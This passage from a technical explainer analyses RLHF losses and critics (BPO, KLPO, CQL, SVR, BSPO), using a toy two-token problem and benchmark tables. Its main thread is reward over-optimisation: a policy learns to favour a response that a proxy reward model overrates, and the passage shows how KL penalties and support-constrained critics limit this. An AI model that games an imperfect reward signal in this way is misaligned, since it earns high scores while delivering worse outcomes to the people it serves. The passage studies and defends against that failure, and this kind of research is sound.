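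$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})(s)$$

at every state. The advantage here is an ordinary one, with no KL terms. The solution is an exponential tilt of the sampler, and its log-partition takes a convenient form. Because advantages average to zero under the sampler, the log-partition at each state equals the KL divergence of the sampler from the new policy, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)(s)$.

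Adding up these conditions removes the critic. Each advantage is the difference between the values of two consecutive states, so the advantages along a response add up to its final reward minus the prompt's value. The error for a whole response is

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y) - V^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(x)}{\tau} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)(s_t) \right].$$

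$V^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(x)$ is the sampler's average reward on the prompt, which the average score of several responses estimates without bias.

Song and colleagues prove that minimising the expected square of $\delta$ gives the same policy as solving the problem separately at every state the sampler can reach. The KL terms make the error at each token average to zero under the sampler, given the text so far. If the total error is zero for every response, its expected value given any partial response is also zero. Errors at different tokens therefore can't cancel, so each one must be zero.

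The loss that they use in practice is much simpler, and it loses some of these properties. They make four approximations:

- They replace $\delta$ in the gradient by its value at the start of the batch, before the policy has moved.
- They estimate the prompt's value from a group of 16 responses and divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does.
- They approximate the KL divergence by distinguishing only between the sampled token and all other tokens.
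- They smooth and cap the resulting weights, and stop updating a token when its weight leaves a set range.

The first approximation removes $\tau$ from the loss. In the exact version, $\delta$ shrinks as the policy nears its target, so the updates get smaller, whereas in the practical version they do not shrink and continue until the limit on the weight stops them.

What remains is GRPO's loss with a different weight on each token. GRPO uses the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. BPO uses

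$$\omega = \frac{1.1 - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{1.1 - \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Both weights are 1.2 for a token that goes from 50% to 60%, but they differ greatly for rare tokens. With an upper limit of 1.2, PPO's clip stops raising a 1% token when it reaches 1.2%, while BPO's limit would let it reach about 19% within a single batch. This may help a model find unusual steps in a proof, but in ordinary RLHF it would loosen the limit on the very tokens that the reward model is least likely to have been trained on.

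Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on math problems with checked answers and compared BPO with four other losses under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best checkpoint.

| Method | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPO | 50.5 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 53.0 |
| CISPO | 47.4 | 52.7 | 39.0 | 50.4 |
| DPPO | 46.4 | 55.8 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
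| GSPO | 43.5 | 50.3 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clip | 39.5 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 38.0 |

Choosing checkpoints by their test scores inflates every method's results. BPO's lead doesn't depend on that choice, because at the end of training it averaged 49.4%, compared with 45.5% for the next best method. These results support the practical loss, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem, which is about a different loss.

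### KLPO and old samplers

In large training systems, many machines generate text while another updates the model, so a batch often contains responses from several old versions of the policy. PPO and GRPO multiply each token's update by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ and clip the ratio when it becomes extreme. Zhang's method, KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), uses only the logarithm of the ratio, inside a squared error. If the current policy is 50 times as likely to write a token as the old version that sampled it, an unclipped policy gradient multiplies the update by 50, while the log-ratio is 3.9.

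Zhang shows that BPO's exact loss is a special case of KLPO, and that its gradient needs neither a critic nor an estimate of the prompt's value. For a sampled token, the update is proportional to

$$\left( R(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right) \left( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \right).$$

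With the first factor, raising a token's probability reduces the push to raise it further, a feature that BPO's practical loss drops. The second factor subtracts the average gradient over the sampler's choices, so it averages to zero, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. One response per prompt is enough. The result also holds when a tool returns random outputs, which TBRM's proof doesn't cover.

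Computing that average exactly requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which take a lot of storage. Zhang compares three options that need less. Drawing a few extra tokens from the sampler at each position gives the right gradient on average, but with more noise. Keeping the most likely tokens separate and merging the rest into one group underestimates the KL divergence by the amount within that group. BPO's two-way split needs the least storage and is the least accurate.

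With either kind of merging, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. In RLHF, preference data don't determine that constant, so two equally good reward models, one scoring around 0 and the other around 10, could train different policies.

KLPO's guarantees assume that the system correctly records which sampler produced each response and doesn't filter responses by outcome. Different samplers also imply different target policies, so training on responses from several sampler versions at once leads to a compromise between those targets that depends on how old the responses are. As of October 2026, the case for KLPO is still mathematical, and Zhang lists large-scale experiments as a next step.

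### Anchoring to the reference or to the sampler

BPO and KLPO penalize distance from the sampler, which changes during training, whereas KLQ, ShiQ and TBRM penalize distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which a developer can hold fixed. The two penalties may look alike over one batch, but they lead to different policies over many batches.

The version of KLPO that treats a whole response as one action shows this most simply. Each exact update multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{R(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales. If training starts from the reference policy and each new policy becomes the next sampler, then after $n$ updates

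$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{nR(x,y)/\tau}.$$

This is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\tau/n$ toward a fixed reference. For example, thirty updates at $\tau = 3$ have the same effect as a single penalty of strength 0.1.

The token-level updates of BPO and KLPO reach the same result by a slightly different path. The table shows their exact update applied to the two-token problem at $\tau = 1$, starting from the reference policy.

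| Policy | Probability of "B z" | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.005 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 0 |
| After one update from the sampler | 0.23 | 2.61 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| After two | 0.86 | 5.41 | −1.45 | 4.25 |
| After three | 0.997 | 5.99 | −1.99 | 5.27 |
| Best policy with a fixed reference | 0.34 | 3.03 | 0.29 | 1.25 |

The first update does less damage than the fixed-reference solution, but by the third update the policy almost always writes "B z". Real training takes partial steps, so the policy drifts more slowly. Nothing in the method stops the drift before the proxy reward reaches its maximum, so the developer has to limit it by choosing when to stop training.

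Whether this is a fault depends on the reward. Song and colleagues used no KL penalty against the reference policy, and they had little reason to, because a program checked the answers. There is more reason to use one with a learned reward model, whose errors matter more as the policy moves away from the data.

| Method | Penalty measures distance from | What replaces the log-partition over responses | Reward in the language-model tests |
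|---|---|---|---|
| KLQ | Reference | Value head | Reward model |
| ShiQ | Reference | The model's own logits | Reward model; checked function calls |
| TBRM | Reference | The model's own logits | Checked answers |
| BPO | Sampler | Average reward plus a KL term per token | Checked answers |
| KLPO (token level) | Sampler | A KL term per token | No large-scale tests yet |

A developer can anchor the policy to both the sampler and the fixed reference. With $\alpha = 1$, an exact KLQ update is a step from the sampler, $\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}}\, e^{\hat A/\tau}$, the same form as BPO's, but KLQ's advantage includes the KL penalty for leaving the reference. As the policy drifts, that penalty grows until it offsets the gain in reward, and the updates stop at the fixed-reference solution. BPO or KLPO could do the same if the developer subtracted $\tau_{\text{ref}} \log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$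 from each response's reward. Then $\tau$ would set the size of each step, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ would set how far the policy could eventually move from the reference.

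## How can a critic penalise tokens missing from the preference data?

In the two-token problem, the preference data contain d but not z, and a KL penalty doesn't use this information. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions, have built critics that use this kind of information. Dai and colleagues adapted one for RLHF.

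### Why missing actions get inflated values

An offline critic trains on recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its target for a step includes the value of the next state, which depends on what the current policy would do there. The policy may choose an action that appears nowhere in the dataset, and the network still outputs a value for it, even though no data constrain that value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem extrapolation error and warns that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad if the dataset has nothing similar.

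These errors don't average out, because the policy favours the actions with the highest estimates. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with Jensen's inequality: even if each estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the highest true value. If every action is worth 0 and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54 with ten actions and 3.24 with 1,000. Bootstrapping then copies the inflated estimate into the target for the previous step, so the estimated values of recorded actions rise too.

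The effect is easy to see in control tasks. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions had an average size of 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, while the actions with the highest learned values were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this effect moves a policy, using a region meant to hold 95% of the actions of a policy that only imitates the data. After training, 6.8% of the imitator's actions fell outside the region, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for two methods that improve the policy with a critic.

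Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary online training corrects such errors, because the agent tries the overvalued action and observes its actual reward. In RLHF, the policy also keeps writing new responses and receiving scores for them, but the scores come from the reward model. When the policy tries z, the reward model returns 6, and the critic learns to give z a high value. Only the annotators could correct this, and they have stopped labelling. The fixed dataset that matters for RLHF is therefore the preference data, and the extrapolation error is in the reward model before it reaches the critic.

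### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's loss that pushes down the values of actions the policy currently favours and pushes up the values of recorded actions. The ordinary Bellman target, $\mathcal T^\pi Q'$, is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the previous estimate $Q'$ at the next state, averaged over the policy's actions.

With $w$ as the weight of the penalty, CQL minimises the following, averaged over the states in the data:

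$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \mathcal T^\pi Q'(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives the solution wherever $\beta(a \mid s) > 0$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal T^\pi Q'(s,a) - w\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The correction lowers an action's value if the policy chooses it more often than it appears in the data, and raises it if the policy chooses it less often. The bracket's average over the policy's choices is $\sum_a (\pi - \beta)^2/\beta$, which is never negative, so the critic never overestimates the policy's overall value if $w$ is large enough to cover sampling error. The proof also assumes that $\beta$ gives every action some probability, so it does not cover actions missing from the data.

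CQL was a large advance on earlier methods. On a dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour by a simulated walking robot, it scored 91.1 and the best earlier method scored 2.7, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption about $\beta$ and found two weaknesses in CQL. One is that it penalises good actions that are rare in the data. Suppose that in the two-token problem the preference data follow A with c and d equally often, that $w = 1$, and that the policy always writes d. The correction lowers d from 2 to 1 and raises c from 1 to 2, so a policy that picks the highest value switches to c. The next correction puts d at 3 and c at 0, so the policy switches back. The policy alternates forever at any $w$ above 0.5.

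The other weakness is how the loss treats an action z that is missing from the data. If the policy gives z some probability, the loss pushes z's value down without limit, because no recorded step pulls it back up. If the policy gives z no probability, z drops out of the loss and keeps whatever value it already had.

### Supported Value Regularization

Mao and colleagues wanted a penalty that covers every missing action and leaves the rest alone. Their method, Supported Value Regularization (SVR), minimises

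$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \mathcal T^\pi Q'(s,a)\big)^2\Big] + w \sum_{a:\, \beta(a \mid s) = 0} u(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}\big)^2,$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value and $u$ is any distribution that covers all the actions. The two terms concern different actions, so the exact solution is simple. Supported actions keep their ordinary Bellman target, and all others get $Q_{\min}$.

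| Action | Effect of CQL | Effect of SVR |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, and the policy chooses it more often than the data do | Lowers its value | None |
| Supported, and the policy chooses it less often than the data do | Raises its value | None |
| Unsupported, and the policy sometimes chooses it | Lowers its value without limit | Sets it to $Q_{\min}$ |
| Unsupported, and the policy never chooses it | None | Sets it to $Q_{\min}$ |

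Robot actions are continuous, so a program can't list the missing ones. SVR gets their sum by exploiting a known failure of importance sampling, a technique that estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}\big[f(a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\left[\frac{u(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\, f(a)\right] = \sum_{a:\, \beta(a \mid s) = 0} u(a \mid s)\, f(a).$$

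The second average is meant to equal the first, but it omits every action that $\beta$ never takes, so subtracting it from the first leaves only those actions. The algorithm needs to evaluate $\beta$ only at recorded actions, where a network is most likely to be accurate.

Mao and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze. They recorded 10,000 random steps, then deleted every move to the right in one corner, so that the shortest route used moves missing from the data. Ordinary policy iteration badly overestimated its values and performed poorly. CQL avoided the overestimates, but its policy never converged. SVR found the best route the remaining data supported. On 15 standard datasets from simulated walking and running tasks, SVR scored a total of 1,200.5, against 1,041.2 for the next best method and 1,010.2 for CQL. SVR's lead was largest on poor data. When experts supplied only 20% of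 a dataset and random behaviour the rest, CQL's scores dropped sharply, while SVR's stayed fairly high.

Neural networks separate the two groups of actions less cleanly than the formula does. The weight $w$ has no effect on the exact solution, but it matters in a network because all the values share one set of parameters. Mao and colleagues used 0.001 or 0.02 for the walking and running tasks and 10 for a robot hand. Lin and colleagues also found that the strength of CQL's penalty mattered on a block-moving task. A strength of 2 kept the policy closest to the data, but the success rate peaked at 10 and fell beyond that. They suspect that a very strong penalty flattens all the values together, so the critic no longer separates good actions from bad ones.

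### The behaviour-supported Bellman operator

Dai and colleagues' method is called Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). It applies SVR's rule to tokens:

$$\mathcal T^\pi_\beta Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathcal T^\pi Q(s,a) & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

BSPO uses the same formula as SVR, but for a different problem. SVR's data contain true rewards, and the missing actions are those the critic was never trained on. In BSPO, the critic may be trained on z many times, because the policy generates it and the reward model scores it. The operator overrides that score because the reward model's training data contained no evidence about z.

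Because a vocabulary is finite, BSPO can compare an estimate of $\beta$ with a threshold instead of using importance sampling. Mao and colleagues had rejected thresholds for robots, arguing that they need an extremely precise estimate of $\beta$ where data are lacking. Dai and colleagues rely on the fact that language models are trained to predict the next token. This makes thresholds more plausible for text, though estimates are still least certain for very rare tokens.

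Dai and colleagues define $Q_{\min}$ as $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total from receiving the lowest reward at every step forever. Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and the formula divides by zero. But a response ends and receives a single score, so any number below the lowest possible score works just as well.

Their theory consists of four results.

**Evaluation converges.** The operator sets any two estimates $f_1$ and $f_2$ to $Q_{\min}$ at unsupported tokens, so they no longer differ there. At supported tokens, the new difference is $\gamma$ times an average of the old differences one token later, so it is at most $\gamma$ times the largest old difference. For $\gamma < 1$, the operator is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly brings every starting estimate to the same fixed point $Q^\pi_\beta$. This argument fails at $\gamma = 1$, but evaluation still converges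 for responses of limited length, because the first application gives correct values for the last token, the second for the token before it, and so on back to the prompt.

**The fixed point is never too high.** It equals $Q_{\min}$ at unsupported tokens, and at supported ones it satisfies

$$Q_{\min} \le Q^\pi_\beta(s,a) \le Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The operator replaces some later values with the lowest possible value and is otherwise the same as the ordinary one. These replacements can lower an average but never raise it, and no average can fall below the lowest possible value. "Too high" here means higher than the policy's expected score from the reward model.

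**Greedy improvement gives a supported policy.** The improvement step picks the token with the highest $Q^\pi_\beta$ in every state. Unsupported tokens all have the lowest possible value, $Q_{\min}$, so the step picks a supported token unless every supported token also has that value. The proof overlooks such ties, which could lead the step to pick an unsupported token. Setting $Q_{\min}$ slightly below the lowest possible score prevents them.

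**Later rounds never make the policy worse, and they end at the best supported policy.** Once a policy is supported, it gives zero probability to every token whose value the operator replaced. Those replacements then drop out of all the averages, and $Q^\pi_\beta = Q^\pi$ at supported tokens. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected score from the reward model, with no KL term. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the gain from a new policy $\pi'$ in terms of the old policy's advantages. For undiscounted text it reads

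$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The greedy policy picks the supported token with the highest value. That value is at least the average under the old supported policy, so every term in the sum is zero or positive. When no further gain is possible in any state, the values satisfy the Bellman equation for the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

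### The supported solution of the two-token problem

The algorithm starts from the reference policy, with $Q_{\min} = -3$. In each round, it computes the critic's values exactly and then picks the highest-valued token in every state.

| Critic and round | Value of A | Value of B | Value of z after B | New policy writes | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, round 1 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 6 | A d | 2 | 2 |
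| Ordinary, round 2 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 6 | B z | 6 | −2 |
| Supported, round 1 | 1.50 | 0.96 | −3 | A d | 2 | 2 |
| Supported, round 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −3 | A d | 2 | 2 |

With the ordinary critic, the policy reaches the best response in round 1 and then abandons it. Round 1 also changes what the policy would write after B, from mostly e to always z, so the value of B rises to 6 in round 2. With the supported critic, the policy would write e after B, so the value of B stays at 1 and nothing changes after round 1.

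The policy that always writes "A d" is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, from the reference policy. The best KL-penalised policy at $\tau = 1$ is closer, at 1.25 nats, but it writes "B z" a third of the time and has a true reward of only 0.29. *LASER* (2026) describes the same difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, where penalties on distance from the data's behaviour may either allow unseen actions or limit how much the policy can improve, depending on the measure. In this problem, the KL penalty allows unseen actions at $\tau = 1$ and limits improvement at $\tau = 3$. The supported critic avoids both failures because it can move all the probability onto d without making z any more attractive.

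The operator also does not preserve variety. The supported solution gives the same response every time, and nothing in the operator favours a policy that sometimes writes c or e. A developer who wants varied answers needs to add another term, such as a KL penalty.

### Before the policy is supported

The operator affects supported values until the policy stops choosing unsupported tokens, although Dai and colleagues describe it as penalising unsupported values without affecting supported ones. In round 1 above, B is supported, but its value is 0.96 instead of 1.05 because the reference policy follows it with z 1% of the time.

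A larger probability of z can change the ranking of A and B. Suppose "B e" had a true and proxy reward of 3, which would make it the best response, and the initial policy followed B with z 30% of the time. The supported value of B would be $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 3 = 1.2$, below the 1.5 for A. Exact policy iteration would choose A in round 1, learn to write e after B in the same round, and return to B in round 2. Practical training updates only the states the policy visits, so if the policy has almost stopped writing B, there are few samples for raising the estimated value of B to 3.

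The size of $Q_{\min}$ matters here too, although the theorems hold for any low enough value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a lowest reward of −3, the formula $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ gives $Q_{\min} = -300$. A 1% chance of z would then lower the value of B by 3.

The improvement theorem has a related gap. Dai and colleagues state it for every round, but their proof uses the equality $Q^\pi_\beta = Q^\pi$, which holds only for supported policies. Mao and colleagues restrict the same argument to rounds after the first. This restriction is necessary because the first update can lower the proxy reward. For example, a policy that initially always writes "B z" has a proxy reward of 6, but after one supported update it writes "A d", which has a proxy reward of 2. The drop is welcome here because the true reward rises from −2 to 2.

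The expected score can stay the same for a round and then rise again, because a better choice late in an unused branch takes several rounds to affect the first token. Dai and colleagues are also wrong, then, to say that the improvement is strict until the policy is optimal. Mao and colleagues correctly say that the value strictly improves in at least one state each round. These corrections are small and don't change the final result that exact policy iteration over all states ends at the best supported policy.

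### Supported tokens in an unfamiliar response

The operator checks one token at a time, given everything before it. Its effect depends on how one interprets $\beta$. If $\beta$ were a literal count of the tokens that followed each prefix in the data, a supported response would have to match a recorded response token by token, and the best supported policy could only repeat answers that annotators had seen. It would have no supported tokens for a new prompt.

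BSPO is useful because a network estimates $\beta$ and generalises to new prefixes. But this generalisation also weakens the guarantee, because the network has to estimate which tokens the data support after prefixes that the data don't contain. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that offline methods ignore errors from unseen states when they penalise only unseen actions.

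A long response can therefore pass every per-token check and still be strange as a whole. If each of 300 tokens has probability 0.01 under $\beta$, all of them are above a threshold of 0.001, but the whole response has probability $10^{-600}$. A response made of high-probability tokens can also be strange. Once a response has repeated a sentence several times, a language model tends to give high probability to repeating it, so the estimated $\beta$ may treat an endless loop as well supported even if no annotator ever saw one.

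In Dai and colleagues' own test, the proxy agreed with the gold model much more often on responses made of supported tokens, so token support does indicate, on average, where the reward model is reliable. But an average over responses from RLHF training can't rule out exceptions. A policy that gains nothing from unsupported tokens still gains from any overrated response made of supported ones.

A check on the whole response could catch some odd combinations of ordinary tokens. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the reward model's internal features for a response with its features for responses from the SFT model, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between them. Distance counts for more in directions where the SFT responses vary little. However, the penalty measures departure from the SFT model's responses, which may differ from the responses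 that annotators compared.

Unfamiliar prompts are harder to handle. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for some prompts the reward model may not be reliable on any response, in which case the policy can't avoid unreliable rewards by choosing different tokens.

### Errors inside the data

The theorems guarantee that the policy reaches the highest reward-model score available with supported tokens, but not that it earns a high true reward. Any supported response that the reward model overrates could therefore be the optimum. If the true reward of "A d" were −2 while its proxy reward remained 2, the supported critic would go through the same rounds and end at the same policy. Dai and colleagues state that they assume a well-trained reward model, but in their test the proxy and gold models disagreed on about a quarter of supported pairs.

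The rule also counts a token as supported whether it appears in a given context once or 10,000 times, although the reward for a token seen once may rest on one annotator's hasty choice. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of CQL accounts for the amount of evidence through an allowance for sampling error, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action seen $n$ times. The allowance is therefore 50 times larger for an action seen four times than for one seen 10,000 times.

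Support can also exclude good tokens. If z's score of 6 were correct, the supported policy would still write "A d" and lose 4 points. This could happen often, because a finite dataset misses many rare tokens. The best supported policy is the best that the preference data can justify, but it may be much worse than the best policy overall.

Much of this depends on where the line between supported and unsupported tokens falls, and the line needn't be sharp. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, phase the penalty in. They add to the critic's loss the policy's average of $Q$, with each action weighted by

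$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \hat\beta(a \mid s)/\varepsilon_\beta\big),$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimated behaviour policy. At a threshold of 0.01, an action with an estimated probability of 0.005 gets half the full weight, and one at or above 0.01 gets none. Their estimate of $\beta$ comes from a flow model, a network that can represent several separate clusters of actions. SVR fits a single bell curve, and on data with four clusters such a curve peaks in the empty space between them. A language model's output doesn't have this problem, because it assigns each token its own probability. A gradual penalty could still help with text, since a small error in $\hat\beta$ near the threshold would change a token's value a little instead of dropping it all the way to $Q_{\min}$.

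## How is the supported critic built into PPO, and what did the tests show?

The behaviour-supported operator requires a known β and exact values for every token. To train a real model, BSPO needs an estimate of β, a critic that can represent the supported values, and a way to turn those values into policy updates. Dai and colleagues built all three into PPO.

### One network for scores and support

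Developers who turn a language model into a reward model usually discard the layer that predicts tokens. Dai and colleagues keep this layer and add the scoring layer beside it. The combined network, ScoreLM, processes a finished response once and outputs both its score and the probability of each of its tokens under the estimated β. ScoreLM's training loss has two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \beta(a_t \mid s_t)\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

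The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the next-token loss on the responses in the preference data, and it has little weight. An average token loss of 2 nats would add only 0.02, compared with a preference loss of 0.69 for a reward model that guesses at random.

PPO has to run the reward model on every response anyway, so the support check adds almost no computation. ScoreLM predicted held-out preferences about as well as a standard reward model at all three sizes that Dai and colleagues tried. They expect the second loss to also help the scores generalise, because it preserves the network's language ability.

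The small weight makes it less clear what the estimate of β measures. ScoreLM starts from a pretrained model and is trained on the preference data for only two epochs, so its token probabilities may stay close to the pretrained ones. A token common in web text could then count as supported in a context where it never appears in the preference data.

### The operator for a critic that estimates V

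The operator sets values for tokens ($Q$), but PPO's critic estimates values for prefixes ($V$). By the Bellman equation, lowering the value of a token is equivalent to lowering the value of the text that ends with it. Dai and colleagues therefore give each prefix $s_t$ a target that depends on its last token, $a_{t-1}$:

$$\mathcal T^\pi_{\beta,V} V(s_t) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big] & \text{if } \beta(a_{t-1} \mid s_{t-1}) > 0, \\[4pt] \big[Q_{\min} - r(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]/\gamma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

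They prove that repeated application converges to one value function, and that this function gives the same action values as the original operator. They chose this form because they expected it to make training more stable.

The working version replaces the second line with a constant, $V_{\min} = -15$, and counts a token as supported if its estimated probability is above $\varepsilon_\beta = 10^{-4}$. One training step then goes as follows:

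1. The sampler writes one response to each prompt.
2. ScoreLM scores each response and supplies the probability of every token under β. The algorithm also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token.
3. GAE combines these rewards with the critic's current values to give each token an advantage.
4. PPO's clipped loss updates the policy.
5. The algorithm checks the last token of every prefix. If the token is supported, the critic's target is the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the critic's value for the next prefix. If it is not, the target is −15.
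6. The critic takes a gradient step to reduce its squared distance from these targets.

The support check in step 5 is the main difference from ordinary PPO. The target in that step reaches only one token ahead, so information about the final score moves slowly back to earlier tokens, as it does with the one-step loss that ShiQ avoids. Training the critic on complete returns would be faster, but it would bypass the −15.

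The experiments used a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes the policy's choices more random than its own probabilities imply. It roughly triples the odds of a one-in-a-thousand token relative to a near-certain one, so unsupported tokens were probably more common than they would be at the usual temperature of 1.

### What λ does to the penalty

In the theory, the advantage of an unsupported token is $Q_{\min} - V(s)$, regardless of the finished response's score. PPO reproduces this only at $\lambda = 0$. At higher $\lambda$, GAE also adds later rewards, including the score that the operator was meant to override, and gives the critic's value for the next prefix a weight of only $\gamma(1-\lambda)$.

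The two-token problem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a separate end token follows the second token, as in real text, and the critic has learned its targets exactly under the reference policy. Then "B z" has value −15, "B e" has value 1, and B has value $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 15 = 0.84$. With $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, the advantage of z is $21\lambda - 15.84$.

| λ | Advantage of z, ordinary critic | Advantage of z, supported critic | Advantage of e, supported critic |
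|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | −15.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 4.95 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 4.95 | 4.11 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4.95 | 5.16 | 0.16 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty only shifts the baseline, adding 0.21 to the advantages of both e and z. At the common setting of 0.95, it lowers z's advantage by less than 1, and PPO still makes z more likely. PPO would start to make z less likely only at a $\lambda$ below about 0.75. Adding more text after z doesn't change this if the later tokens are supported, because only the prefix that ends in z gets the value −15.

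This is a hard case because a single token adds 5 points to the score. Most rare tokens hardly change a response's score, so even a weak penalty could make them less likely before they build up into something the reward model overrates. If the usual value of a prefix is 0, the penalty on one isolated unsupported token at $\lambda = 0.95$ is $0.05 \times 15 = 0.75$ points.

Runs of unsupported tokens are penalized more heavily, because each token adds another prefix with a value of −15. In the example above, six in a row would be enough to make the first token's advantage negative at $\lambda = 0.95$.

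Bootstrapping also lowers the value of supported text that tends to lead to unsupported tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens left and will score 5 if all of them are supported. The supported value is 3.1 if each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, and −7.7 if the chance is 1%. An early token that leads into the riskier kind of passage lowers the values of many consecutive prefixes, so its advantage includes most of this difference even at $\lambda = 0.95$. The practical algorithm may therefore discourage risky passages much more strongly than isolated rare tokens.

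One side effect of the method is that an unsupported token leaves the next token with a baseline of −15, and so with a large positive advantage. In the example, the end token after "B z" gets an advantage of 21. This effect cancels on average over all the tokens the policy could have chosen there, but BSPO samples only one response per prompt, so a given batch raises the probability of whichever token happened to follow. The method also has a problem with the end token itself. Algorithms normally fix the value after the end of a response at zero, so there is no prefix whose value could include the penalty, and a response that stops in an unlikely place, such as the middle of a sentence, would not be penalized for it.

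Dai and colleagues' list of hyperparameters doesn't include $\lambda$, $\gamma$ or the coefficient of the KL term. The values might be in their code, but Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that they found no public implementation and had to write their own. So the strength of the penalty and the contribution of the KL term in the original experiments are unknown.

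### The synthetic tests

For their main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained a gold model from Llama 3 8B on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They then used it to label 30,000 examples, on which they trained three proxies: GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), TinyLlama (1.1 billion) and ShearedLlama (2.7 billion). The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned Llama model from 2023. GPT-2 and Alpaca split text into different tokens, so the support check for the smallest proxy needs a way to match them. The paper doesn't describe one.

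BSPO had five competitors, all of which also used ScoreLM's scores:

- **PPO** without a KL penalty.
- **PPO with a KL penalty** for leaving the initial model.
- **Constrained PPO**, which uses trial runs to find the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall. It then holds the policy at that proxy score while keeping it as close as possible to the initial model.
- **Worst-case optimisation**, which trains four reward models and uses the lowest of their scores.
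- **Uncertainty-weighted optimisation**, which uses the average of the four scores minus a multiple of their variance.

With BSPO, both proxy and gold reward rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, and BSPO finished with the highest gold reward each time. Most of the other methods over-optimised. The two methods that combine four reward models may have failed because all four models were trained on the same data and could overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

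Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near the chosen score, but the gold reward kept changing. Responses with the same proxy score can differ in quality, so limiting the score alone can't keep the policy at the point where it did well in the trial runs.

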